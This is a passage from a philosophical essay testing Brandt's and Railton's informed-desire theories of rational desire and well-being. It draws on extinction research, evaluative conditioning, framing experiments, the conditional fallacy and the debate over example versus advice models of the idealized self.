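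*Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes a trial of the method with patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder. The therapist asks what the patient is most worried will happen, and together they turn the answer into a prediction they can check, such as "I will suffocate". The patient estimates how likely it is, then does an exercise that tests it. The theory is that the bigger the surprise, the more the patient learns. But Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) write in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the account's assumptions "remains elusive", and they single out the assumption about surprise.

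If the account is right, exposure therapy is an example of a fact changing a feeling, as Brandt hoped. The patient expected to suffocate and didn't. But the fear came with a prediction that could turn out false, whereas the man who wants fame for its own sake need not be predicting anything. He could lose every false belief about what fame brings and still want it. So success in treating fears may be weak evidence that facts can remove desires like his.

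Sennett's complaint that effective therapies mix facts with relaxation applies especially to systematic desensitization. Bouton explains that Joseph Wolpe, who introduced the treatment in 1958, based it on experiments with counterconditioning. Patients deliberately connect the thing they fear with relaxation, so relaxation is the new response they learn, not just an aid to taking in facts. If Brandt removes relaxation, as his rules require, only ordinary extinction is left.

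Sennett suggests that perhaps nobody can tell how much the facts contribute by themselves. This is probably too pessimistic, since researchers can give some patients a whole treatment and others only part of it. But if they measured only symptoms or behaviour, they still wouldn't know whether an intrinsic desire had changed.

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), patients learn to identify and correct distorted beliefs. Leder, in *Know Thyself*, accepts that CBT works but doubts that it works by correcting the beliefs that caused the trouble. If he is right, its success does not settle the matter in Brandt's favour. In an example he takes from a training handbook, a patient at home on a Saturday afternoon thinks that she should have a date that night. The therapist asks what it would mean if she didn't, then what her answer means, and after three questions she says that nobody loves her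 and she will always be alone. CBT theorists would say she has uncovered a core belief that was influencing her all along. Leder thinks it more likely that she is making sense of her mood as she goes, guided by the therapist's theory, and that a therapist with a different theory would have helped her find a different explanation.

Therapists disagree about why the same technique works. When exposure cures a phobia, behaviourists say it changed a conditioned response, while CBT theorists say it changed a belief. Some CBT theorists say every effective therapy works by changing beliefs, whatever its practitioners think they are doing. Leder replies that this claim assumes the beliefs whose role is in doubt.

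His argument also raises a problem for cognitive psychotherapy that he doesn't discuss. Suppose the man who wants fame traces the desire to his childhood. He may be right, but people tend to find this sort of story when they look for one. If the story is false, he will spend weeks reminding himself that applause is not his mother's affection, when her affection had nothing to do with his desire. The desire might fade anyway. A false story would then have worked as well as a true one, so the fading would not show that the desire had failed a test against the facts.

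### Likes that outlast their causes

Fear of a tone includes an expectation of shock, but many desires seem more like simple likings. Psychologists study how likings form through "evaluative conditioning", in which they show people something neutral together with something pleasant or unpleasant, and people come to like or dislike the neutral thing. Brandt thought many desires begin much like this.

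Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, suggested that two kinds of learning are involved. A person may learn that one thing signals another, as a tone signals a shock, or the person's feelings about one thing may transfer to the other. They argued that likings of the second kind resist extinction. This makes some sense, because a liking that doesn't rest on a prediction isn't undermined when the prediction fails. If the woman's fondness for taps is like this, a month of dry taps might teach her not to expect a drink without making her any less fond of taps.

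Later findings are less clear-cut. *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, a large meta-analysis by Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), contains evidence that extinction can weaken these likings. The result may also depend on how researchers measure them. People who rate something before and after seeing it many times on its own sometimes report liking it less, but indirect measures, which don't ask for an opinion, tend to show no such change. Perhaps being asked twice encourages people to revise their answer.

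*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* combined the results of seven experiments on likings formed in two ways. In some experiments, people's own actions had led to pleasant or unpleasant results. In others, a neutral thing only shared an element with something people already liked or disliked. Both methods strongly changed what people liked, and there was little evidence that extinction reversed either change. In the one experiment that tried counterconditioning on likings formed through action, ratings fell when the researchers replaced pleasant results with unpleasant ones. So new bad experiences may weaken a liking when the absence of the old good ones doesn't.

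Facts about a pairing seem to weaken the liking it produces but not remove it. *The effect of irrelevant pairings on evaluative responses* tested, in three experiments with 1,052 participants, the effect of knowing that two things that appear together are unrelated. In the first experiment, telling people this weakened the acquired likings but did not eliminate them, and in the second, pairings that people knew to be irrelevant still produced a liking.

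This is probably the closest of these findings to Brandt's idea, because the participants had a relevant fact and still liked the thing to some extent. It isn't a full test of cognitive psychotherapy, since an experimenter's explanation differs from weeks of vivid reflection. The likings were also new and presumably slight, and a person can like the look of something without wanting to act on it. Still, a fondness formed at the age of five seems unlikely to be easier to remove than one formed in a laboratory that morning.

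Counterconditioning may not solve Brandt's problem either, though he could allow it if the unpleasant associations were accurate. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change attitudes and behaviour through such pairings, concludes that they are "minimally efficient", with larger effects immediately afterwards than after a delay. When the man pictures strangers interrupting his dinner, he is trying something similar on himself. It might work better for him because the interruptions would be a real consequence of fame and not an arbitrary pairing, but the effect could still fade within a few months.

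None of this research measured intrinsic desire in Brandt's sense. The rat experiments measured fear and lever pressing, clinicians recorded behaviour, and the conditioning studies mostly measured liking. To test directly whether facts remove such desires, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still want something if they set aside all thought of its consequences, give them the facts vividly and repeatedly, and then ask again, more than once and in more than one place.

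### Where and when to check

Suppose the man reflects on fame every evening at home, and after six weeks he no longer wants it. Then he goes to a prizegiving at his old school and wants it as much as ever. We would expect this from renewal, although it might not happen. To apply Brandt's theory, we have to decide whether the desire survived the reflection.

Brandt's early definition, which required only vivid awareness of the facts, may help. It tests whether the man would want fame at the prizegiving with the facts vividly before him, so it doesn't matter if the desire returns once he stops thinking about them. The 1979 definition leaves it unclear whether the desire has to survive during cognitive psychotherapy or after it.

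Research on reminders gives Brandt some support here. Bouton describes experiments by Cody Brooks in which rats received a brief cue from their extinction sessions just before a test. The cue reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. A fact can work as such a cue, and people can take it with them. This may also be a better reason than Brandt's own for requiring that the facts come to mind at an appropriate time. A smoker who thinks of the cancer ward while reaching for a cigarette is learning in the situation where the desire will return.

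But there are many such situations, and not all of them are places. Bouton also counts the passage of time and the internal effects of drugs as contexts. A drinker might go over the facts every morning, sober, and feel no desire for alcohol, then want more after the first glass of the evening. He may not be able to draw on what he learned sober when he is drunk. A philosopher also can't simply list the relevant contexts in advance, because the animal learns what serves as the context, as the title of *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* indicates.

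One procedure can weaken a response less than another but do more to slow its return. In experiments in Bouton's laboratory, some animals still received food on one in eight extinction trials. Their response faded less than it did under ordinary extinction, but it came back more slowly when the food resumed. If desires behave like this, the way of presenting the facts that looks best on the last day of cognitive psychotherapy would differ from the one that looks best a year later.

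Brandt could call a desire irrational only if it would disappear in every context. Then very few learned desires would be irrational, because most of them would return in some old surroundings. Or he could call a desire irrational if it would disappear in any context, but then a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother might again count as irrational. The most sensible choice is probably the context in which the person will act on the desire, since that is where a mistake would matter. But the man acts in more than one place. If he would still want fame at his old school with the facts in mind, but not at home, the desire is rational only at the school. And since Brandt wants "rationally desired" to replace "good", fame would also be good only there.

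## Which facts are used and how they are represented

The main theories disagree about which facts a person should have in mind when testing a desire. Murphy contrasts Sidgwick and Railton, who require perfect or full information, with Brandt, who requires only established facts. Rosati (1995) says that Brandt's theory is not quite a full-information account.

Railton's standard may also require less than omniscience. In the formula that Loeb (1995) quotes, the person is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", so he presumably need not know the mass of a distant star. But he must know everything true about his own life, including things that nobody will ever find out.

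Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), starts from false beliefs. A man wants a gin and tonic and thinks his bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams denies that the man has any reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He also discounts any desire that exists only because of a false belief. Taken alone, this condition is the least demanding, since it removes errors without adding knowledge. Williams goes further by allowing that a fact someone doesn't know can give them a reason, and by treating imagination as part of deliberation.

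In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis asks what people would value if they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being valued. Sobel reports that Lewis supported this approach by appealing to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they often try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their judgement more afterwards.

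The same desire can count as rational under one of these conditions and irrational under another. Suppose a man has played chess with a friend every Thursday evening for twenty years, and he wants these evenings for their own sake. The friend despises him but has never told anyone or left any sign of it.

By Brandt's standard the desire probably survives, because there is no publicly accessible evidence against it. By Railton's standard the man would know about the contempt and would probably want himself to stop going. If we only remove his false beliefs, the result depends on whether the truth replaces them. He may well lose the desire if he learns that his friend is not fond of him, but if he is left with no opinion about this, he may still want to keep going on Thursdays.

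Accurate imagination could support either answer. The man can imagine the board, the jokes and the walk home exactly as they will be without finding the contempt, since he never notices it. To find it, he would also have to imagine the evening from his friend's side. Whether he should depends on whether his good includes anything beyond how his life seems to him.

### Facts that nobody can discover yet

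Loeb argues that a standard of available information makes a person's good relative to their era. The chess player's case shows how this could happen. Suppose psychologists one day learn to detect hidden contempt from a recording of someone's voice, and two men have exactly the same sort of friendship a century apart, one before the discovery and one after. If we replace "good" with "rationally desired", as Brandt proposed, the evenings would be good for the earlier man but bad, or at least not good, for the later one, even though the friendships differ only in what an outsider could find out about them.

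Brandt could accept this result for the word "rational". It is natural to say that the smoker of 1850 was not irrational, but much less natural to say that smoking was good for him. If he keeps the available-information standard, Brandt has a plausible account of when people are at fault for wanting something, but he should probably stop offering it as an account of what is good.

Loeb's argument rests on two intuitions about a person's good. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be connected in some way to what moves that person. The epistemic intuition is that ignorance makes people's desires a poor guide to their good. Loeb thinks Brandt's theory fails to satisfy the epistemic intuition. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present his challenge as a dilemma in which full-information theories can accommodate either intuition but not both.

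Railton needs the claim that the chess player's desire shows what is good for him only if he would still have it once he knew the facts. The notes state the epistemic principle as the claim that how things go for someone depends partly on how well informed they are. This is not quite what Railton needs, because the chess player's ignorance need not make his life worse and might even make it more pleasant.

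A full-information standard doesn't depend on the date, since what is true about the chess player's friend doesn't change when psychologists invent a new instrument. But Loeb argues that Railton's idealization undermines his own internalism, the view that a person's good must be able to engage that person's motives. The more the idealized man knows that the actual man doesn't, the less reason there is to expect the same things to move both.

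Full information also makes the test much harder to use. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want. Someone could attempt Brandt's procedure over a few weeks and learn something from it, but the chess player can't attempt Railton's because he has no way of discovering the fact that matters most. Railton can reply that he is defining a person's good, not telling people how to find it. That seems right, since a man may have an illness that no doctor can detect. But his account then lacks one of the attractions of Brandt's theory, which was supposed to help people criticize their desires.

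One compromise is to count the facts that people could eventually discover with better instruments and more time. Then the two chess players would get the same verdict. But we would have to say how much better the instruments could be, and even unlimited time might not be enough to discover private contempt that leaves no trace.

### The same fact in different forms

Velleman objects that all of these proposals treat "having the facts in mind" as a single condition, when a person can represent the same fact in different ways. To have a fact in mind, a person must put it into words, picture it, or turn it into a number, and any picture has a scale and a point of view. Two representations of the same fact can both be true and still affect the person's desires differently. The theorist must therefore specify how the person represents the facts, because the facts alone do not determine which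 desires would survive.

Velleman discusses Brandt's example of a professor offered a post in Los Angeles. To apply his argument, suppose the professor would have to drive forty minutes each way, 240 days a year. He can think of each drive as about as long as a symphony, or he can add the drives up to 320 hours a year, which is more than thirteen 24-hour days. He can picture the motorway from a helicopter at dusk, as a slow stream of lights, or from the driver's seat in August, behind a lorry. He might want the post after one evening's reflection and not want it after the next, without having learned anything in between.

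Brandt could try to settle this by choosing the most vivid version. The view from the lorry driver's seat is probably more vivid than the figure of 320 hours, but a good photograph of the lights at dusk might be just as vivid as that view. If vividness decides the matter, the professor's answer depends on how well he happens to imagine each thing.

The problem also affects which facts go into the test. Brandt defines a relevant fact by its effect on the desire, so if the symphony leaves the professor unmoved and the thirteen days appal him, the length of the drive is relevant in one form and irrelevant in the other. Brandt therefore can't list the relevant facts first and decide afterwards how the person should represent them.

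Experiments on framing support the claim that equivalent descriptions can have different effects. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked one group to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and only 22% chose it.

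The experiment supports Velleman less than it may seem to, because it measured choices rather than intrinsic desires. Everyone in both groups presumably wanted fewer people to die, and the different wordings may have changed how they pursued that aim without changing the aim itself. If so, framing is a bigger problem for Brandt's test of actions than for his test of intrinsic desires.

But Brandt can't easily confine the problem to actions, because the new associations that are supposed to undo a desire depend on what the person pictures. If the professor has always loved driving for its own sake, six weeks of picturing stationary lorries would probably affect this love differently from six weeks of picturing lights at dusk. Because Brandt relied on conditioning, he can't easily say that how the facts are represented doesn't matter. Someone who thought that desires respond to facts as beliefs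 respond to evidence could perhaps say so.

### When vividness misleads

Velleman's argument does not rule out that there is a best way to represent a fact and that Brandt merely failed to describe it. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard gives reasons to doubt that the most vivid true representation is the best, though we might suppose it is because Brandt wanted the facts to be as vivid as possible.

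In one of his cases, a dinner guest vividly pictures the food being digested inside everyone else at the table, and as a result he might lose all desire to eat in company. He has made no mistake about digestion, and the effect is specific to this one desire, so Brandt would have to count the facts as relevant. If the effect lasted, Brandt would have to say that the guest's earlier wish to eat with his friends was irrational. Most people would say that the wish was fine and that he lost it because he dwelt on digestion.

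Brandt might hope that repetition would solve the problem by wearing away the guest's disgust. That is plausible for this guest, since surgeons see the insides of bodies all week and presumably still enjoy dinner with their friends. But if repetition can dull the effect of a true and vivid picture, it can also dull the effect of the pictures on which Brandt relies. A smoker who has pictured the cancer ward five hundred times may have stopped minding it, and it would be odd to conclude from this that his desire for cigarettes had passed a test.

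If the smoker should picture the cancer ward as he reaches for a cigarette, then by the same reasoning the guest should think about digestion as he picks up his spoon. Someone who accepts the first but says that dinner is the wrong time to think about digestion must already think that cancer is relevant to whether to smoke in a way that digestion isn't relevant to whether to have dinner with friends. That may be obviously true, but it is a judgement about reasons, and Brandt wanted to do without such judgements until the test was over.

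Gibbard concludes that "rational" cannot mean what a person would want after vivid exposure to the facts. On his own view, someone who calls a desire rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it and does not predict how such exposure would affect it. This explains how people can know exactly what effect the picture of the soup would have and still think that the guest should ignore it. Anyone defending the test against Gibbard therefore needs a principled way to exclude the picture.

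### Choosing among true representations

The most obvious way to avoid choosing among representations of the facts is to use them all. Under a strict version of this test, a desire would be rational only if it survived every true representation. Hardly any desire would pass, since an ingenious writer can describe almost anything people enjoy, including eating, sex and caring for babies, in a way that is both accurate and repellent.

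A milder version would have the person consider all the representations together and see what they wanted on balance. But there is no fixed number of representations. We can add ten descriptions of the professor's drive that make it sound tedious, or ten that make it sound restful, and the balance will depend on how many of each we include. Seeing both sides also doesn't always produce a settled preference. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky describe people who learned that they had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. Even after rereading both, they typically still wanted to play safe when the question was about saving lives and to gamble when it was about deaths, though they also wanted to be consistent.

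Another reply is that the person should use the most accurate representation. Sobel's account of why anyone idealizes desires helps explain what this means. He says extra information and experience are meant to give the person a more accurate understanding of what the option would be like for them. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, steers the result towards a favoured flavour.

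Sobel's standard handles the dinner case rather well. The other guests are digesting their food, but that is not part of what it is like to have dinner with them, so a guest who pictures it has a less accurate idea of his evening than one who thinks about the conversation. The standard also favours the view from the driver's seat over the view from the helicopter, because the professor will be in the car. The ice-cream test suggests that we can sometimes choose the conditions for a good comparison without first deciding which option we ought to prefer, which is what Brandt needed.

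However, the symphony and the thirteen days are both correct figures, so accuracy gives us no reason to prefer either. We could ask the professor to imagine the drives one at a time, as he will experience them, and ignore the total. But some people would say that the total is what he overlooks when he takes each morning as it comes. The standard also works best when the person wants an experience. If a woman wants her children to be happy after her death, she won't experience getting what she wants, so she has no experience to imagine more accurately. The chess player's case had the same limitation, since his Thursdays would seem the same to him whether his friend liked him or not.

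The last reply lets the person choose, so the test uses only representations that the person accepts as a fair picture of what they care about. The dinner guest can say that he likes his friends' company and that their stomachs have nothing to do with it. A subjectivist should find this attractive, because the standard comes only from the person's own attitudes.

People can also use this freedom to protect desires that ought to fail the test. The man who wants fame might accept the applause as a fair picture and reject the interrupted dinners as nit-picking. The smoker could say that the cancer ward is morbid and has nothing to do with what he likes about smoking. We could require people to choose their rules before they know the effect, and to apply them to all their desires. A man who excludes gruesome medical detail when he thinks about smoking would then have to exclude it when he decides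 whether to keep a motorcycle. This would catch some self-serving choices, but someone who hates gruesome detail everywhere would still pass, even though he might be the person who most needs to think about it.

The defender could add that only the choices of a well-informed person count. But then we have to ask how that person represented the facts when choosing which representations to accept, which raises Velleman's question again.

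Combining these replies may work better than using any one alone. The person might look for representations that match what the option will be like, consider facts beyond their own experience where the desire concerns such facts, and check whether the desire persists under more than one description. That would be sensible advice for the professor, but it is not value-free in the way Brandt intended, because somebody has to judge what a desire concerns.

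### One tie under three descriptions

The difficulty is greater when the descriptions come from different sciences. Suppose a father wants, for its own sake, to stay close to his grown-up daughter. In everyday terms, he taught her to swim, she rings him on Sundays, and they have had the same argument about his driving for ten years.

A biologist can describe the same tie by explaining how parental care evolved. According to a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection can favour helping a relative when

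> rB > C

Here B is the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and r is the relatedness between helper and relative, which is one half for a parent and child. The biologist might add that hormones such as oxytocin play a part in attachment. In physical terms, two large collections of atoms are some distance apart. On Sundays one of them makes the air vibrate near a microphone, and a loudspeaker soon makes the air vibrate near the other.

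All three descriptions are true, and the biology and physics belong to the accepted science of our day, so they meet Brandt's condition on information. Whether they are relevant depends on how they would affect this particular father. The biology might make him feel part of something very old, or it might make him feel tricked, as if he had never really cared about his daughter but only about his genes.

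If he draws the second conclusion, he is mistaken. Hamilton's rule helps explain how a disposition to care for children could spread, but it doesn't imply that parents want to spread their genes. Most parents who have ever lived had never heard of genes. His desire would therefore have weakened because of a new false belief, and a test that excludes false beliefs would correct this. Much the same applies if he concludes from the physics that his daughter is nothing but atoms and therefore not worth ringing, because he has added a value judgement to what physicists can tell him about what she is made of.

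If he avoids these mistakes, both sciences may leave his desire as it was, or they may change it. After weeks of picturing a cloud of atoms whenever the telephone rang, he might look forward to Sundays less, even though he believed nothing false. The dinner guest stopped enjoying company in the same way.

The replies give different results. The father's desire to stay in touch with his daughter would fail if it had to survive every true description. Sobel's standard favours the everyday description because it comes closest to conveying what staying in touch with her would be like, although a physicist could fairly say that the physical description is far more precise. If the father decides, he will probably choose the everyday description too. But another father who has grown tired of his daughter might sincerely say that the biological description is the honest one and that bringing up the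 swimming lessons is sentimental.

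## What the informed self wants and what it would advise

A full-information account must specify which facts the idealized self has taken in and how those facts are represented. It also needs an output rule to get from the idealized self's desires to a verdict about the actual self. The simplest rule is that whatever the idealized self wants for itself is good for the actual self.

This rule gives the right answer about a glass of poison, since the informed person doesn't want to drink it and drinking it would be bad for the uninformed one. It fails when being informed changes what a person needs. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. By the simplest rule, looking them up is not good for her.

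The idealized self may also have interests that suit nobody else. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self may want a hard problem to work on, but we can learn little from this about what would make the labourer's life go well. Similarly, someone who has tasted hundreds of good wines may want an expensive bottle that would be wasted on the person he used to be.

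### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers call the mistake in the film case the conditional fallacy, after the title of a 1978 paper by Shope. The fallacy is to explain a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition, when that condition would change the fact. Suppose someone says that the light in a closed fridge is on if and only if a person who opened the door would find it on. Opening the door turns on the light, so this gives the wrong answer for every working fridge that is closed. In the film case, we want to know whether a person who lacks information needs it, but we consult someone who has all of it.

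Brandt's rule that a rational desire must survive cognitive psychotherapy seems to have the same flaw. Suppose a woman spends her Saturdays in a county archive, trying to find out what became of her great-grandmother. She wants to know this for its own sake. The answer is in a parish register that anyone can consult, so it counts as available information. It is also relevant, because learning it would affect this desire in particular. But once she has the answer clearly in mind, she no longer wants to find out. Her desire doesn't survive, so Brandt would have to call it irrational.

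Brandt could reply that she has satisfied her desire, not lost it. The distinction is natural, but he would have to add it to his definition.

### Railton's repair

Railton keeps the idealized self, which he calls A+, and calls the actual person A. He asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, "were he to find himself in the actual condition and circumstances of A", rather than what A+ wants now. The answers show A's objective interests, and something is good for A if it would satisfy one of them.

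In Railton's example, Lonnie feels miserable while travelling abroad and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect by introspection, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear liquids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, he might want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to drink them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants better matched his interests.

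Railton thinks that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because of what Lonnie-Plus wishes. He compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might give an event a probability of one fifth because that is its objective probability, but their judgement doesn't explain why the probability is one fifth.

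Lonnie's case doesn't by itself show why we need the more complicated question, because if Lonnie-Plus has the same dehydrated body, he will want clear liquids for himself too. Railton makes the difference clearer in a footnote, where he points out that A+ presumably wants no more information, because there is none left to get, but might still want to want more if he were in A's place.

### Following an example and taking advice

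Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, distinguished two models of what people have reason to do. On the example model, they have reason to do what their idealized self would want to do in their circumstances. On the advice model, they have reason to do what their idealized self would want them to do. Smith's subject is reasons for action, but we can state the same two rules for a person's desires:

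On the example version of the test, A's desire for X passes if A+, A's fully informed self, would want X for A+. On the advice version, it passes if A+ would want A to want X in A's circumstances.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes the case that Smith used, a variation on one by the philosopher Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her idealized self would therefore want her to leave the court and calm down, although the idealized self needs to do neither.

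The models also give different results for the woman in the archive. Her idealized self knows what happened to the great-grandmother and so no longer wants to find out. On the example model, the actual woman's desire therefore fails the test, whatever the answer is and however much she enjoys looking for it.

On the advice model, the verdict depends on what the search would be like. If she will find the register next spring and, while searching, meet a cousin who becomes a close friend, her idealized self would probably want her to keep the desire. If the register burned in 1940 and the search will take up the next twenty years, her idealized self would probably want her to lose it. The advice model is a clear improvement on the example model, which leaves out these facts even though most people would consider them.

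Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's account is enough of an improvement. In his example, David is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose the idealized David has become a fan of music and wants the actual David to go. Zhuang argues that this doesn't make going good for the actual David, who may not care for music at all. If we say instead that David should go because he already likes music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of his state of mind.

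The example leaves out whether David would enjoy the festival if he went. Someone with no feeling for music can quickly come to love it. Railton includes the ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine a person's interests, so idealized David would take it into account. If David wouldn't enjoy the music, a sensible adviser wouldn't tell him to go. But this reply assumes that the adviser cares whether David enjoys himself, which Railton's description of A+ doesn't guarantee.

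### What the adviser takes as given

An adviser has to treat some of the person's psychology as fixed, as the squash player's adviser does with her anger, but Tubert points out that it would be a mistake to treat all of it that way. A craving for pickles may give someone a reason to eat pickles, but wanting what he thinks is gin gives Williams's drinker no reason to drink the petrol in his glass.

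She suggests that the adviser should hold fixed the person's capabilities and unmotivated desires, which are those not reached by reasoning from other desires. The adviser would keep the wish for a gin and tonic, which is unmotivated, but drop the wish to drink from this particular glass, because it depends on the first wish and a false belief.

Tubert uses this proposal to answer Robert Johnson's objection, a version of which Sobel has also raised, that reasons should be able to move people. The squash player's reason to leave the court may move neither her nor her idealized self. She may be too upset to think of leaving, and her idealized self is not angry and so has no need to calm down. Tubert replies that a reason only has to be capable of moving the person, so it is enough if the player could, in some possible situation, leave because she saw what she would otherwise do.

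Her proposal works well for the squash player, but under it the test would correct few intrinsic desires. The man who wants fame for its own sake has an unmotivated desire, so his adviser would have to accept it as part of his circumstances. If wanting fame was ruining his sleep, the adviser could recommend that he avoid prizegivings, but could not dismiss the desire on the ground that it fades under vivid reflection. Tubert is explaining reasons for action, so this is no objection to her. However, anyone who hopes to correct intrinsic desires must let the adviser hold fewer of them fixed.

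Railton seems willing to do this. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), asks what A+ contributes if he has A's ultimate desires and is only better at satisfying them. We could then leave A+ out and say that A's good is whatever would best satisfy those desires. In the comments, the blogger reports that he asked Railton, who answered roughly that taking in so much information might change the ultimate desires too.

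The author finds this puzzling. If learning all the facts about snails somehow gave people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass, he thinks this would reveal a fault in their psychology and give them no reason to count grass. A commenter suggests that Railton could accept that counting grass would be good for such people, and add that we have little reason to think we are like them. On the advice model, one could also reply that an idealized self who had acquired this desire need not want the actual self to acquire it, because he would know how dull the actual self would find counting grass. But this reply also depends on the adviser's good will.

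### Where the adviser's good will comes from

Shemmer argues that the advice model depends on good will without explaining it. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but not about what is good for the neighbour. The idealized self has different goals from the actual self and might likewise want things for its own purposes. If it wanted a life of leisure for itself and one of hard work for the actual self, we should conclude that it had a perverse desire to see the actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for anyone.

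Shemmer argues that the obvious remedy, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, is circular. Being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, and the theory was meant to explain what well-being is.

He wants a requirement that does not mention well-being, and he settles on respect for the person's autonomy. The adviser may want the actual self to have a desire only if it would be rational for the actual self to adopt it on learning of the advice. The actual self, or someone the actual self could reasonably trust, must therefore be able to understand a justification for adopting it. The drinker's case easily meets this requirement, since he could check the glass for petrol and he wants to stay alive.

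The requirement causes trouble for new tastes. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, tasting vanilla caused this preference but did not justify it, and the adviser cannot appeal to any goal the man already has. If the adviser says vanilla would give him more pleasure, the theory relies on pleasure, which Shemmer thinks desire theories were supposed to explain. He concludes that the only workable version of the advice model leaves out things most people would count as good for the man.

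This conclusion seems too strong. The man presumably wants to enjoy his dessert, and the adviser can tell him ordinary facts about his behaviour, such as that he would ask for a second helping of vanilla and choose it again next time. Shemmer's point would hold for someone with no wish to enjoy what he eats, but it is not so clear that vanilla would be good for that person.

Another way to secure the idealized self's good will is to ask what it would want if it were about to become the actual self. If Lonnie-Plus expected to wake up tomorrow as Lonnie, he would have a selfish reason to hope that Lonnie drank something clear. This is one way to understand Railton's talk of A+ stepping into A's shoes. It also avoids Shemmer's circle, because it relies only on people's ordinary concern for their own future. An idealized self without that concern would still be a bad adviser, and good reasoning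 about means would not supply the missing concern.

### A life that looks damaged

Even a well-meaning adviser may have a distorted view of the actual self's life. This is one of Sobel's (1994) objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, which argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author report it, an idealized self who has become used to a kind of perfection may think the actual self so limited that it would be better off dead. We might feel the same about our own future if we were going to suffer severe brain damage. We would compare life after the damage with life before it, and might fail to notice that the later life could still contain plenty worth having.

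Sobel objects that this adviser would recommend death because of the contrast between the two lives, when the question is how good the actual life is for the person living it. He does not claim that an adviser should never recommend death, which may sometimes be right.

Asking the idealized self what it would want if it were about to become the actual self could make this problem worse. Lonnie-Plus would have good reason to look after Lonnie, but he would also face losing almost everything he knows. Some people would rather die than live with advanced dementia, and he might feel the same about becoming Lonnie.

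*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* contains a sharper version of the problem. In it, A's strongest desire is that his mind never decline, and he would rather die than become stupider than he was before. Full information need not remove this desire, so his fully informed self, A+, may share it. For A+, finding himself in A's condition would be a catastrophic decline, so he would want to die in that condition. But A has not declined. The conditional fallacy returns because imagining the change from A+ to A introduces the decline that A dreads.

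The post credits Liz Harman with two repairs. One is to interpret the desire by what it refers to in A's actual life, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. The other is to have A+ suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition, so that he has no decline to dread, and to ask what he wants on that supposition.

A commenter doubts that A+ could do this, because he would have to use his extra knowledge while supposing he lacks it. The author replies that A+ can use facts without treating them as things he already knows. For example, he might find a subject fascinating, imagine never having heard of it, and conclude that he should take a course. Similarly, in the archive case, the idealized woman uses the fact that the answer is in the register, supposes she has never read it, and wants to go and look.

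This removes the sense of loss but leaves open how much of his own outlook the adviser should keep. If Lonnie-Plus also supposes that he has always had Lonnie's tastes and standards, he will want what Lonnie wants, except where Lonnie is mistaken about means. But if he keeps the standards he acquired through his greater knowledge, Lonnie's life may still look poor to him, even though he no longer imagines losing anything.

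Railton might be able to accept some of this, because for most purposes he needs only a ranking of the things A could want. An adviser who thinks Lonnie's whole existence is wretched can still prefer that Lonnie drink water rather than milk. But the adviser's outlook could also distort the ranking. If he found ordinary pleasures trivial, he might rank ten lonely years of study above ten happy years among friends, because study would make Lonnie slightly more like the adviser.

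crazy88 and the co-author consider replacing the single adviser with a parliament. They are writing about a proposal for artificial intelligence, but the idea applies to any advice model. Several versions of the person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, would vote and trade with one another. The post's authors think this avoids Sobel's other objections, including those about how one adviser could experience many lives, but they are less sure that it answers this one. Their doubt seems right. If everyone in the parliament had become far more capable than the actual self, a majority might share the same low opinion of ordinary life.

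### Advice given for someone else's sake

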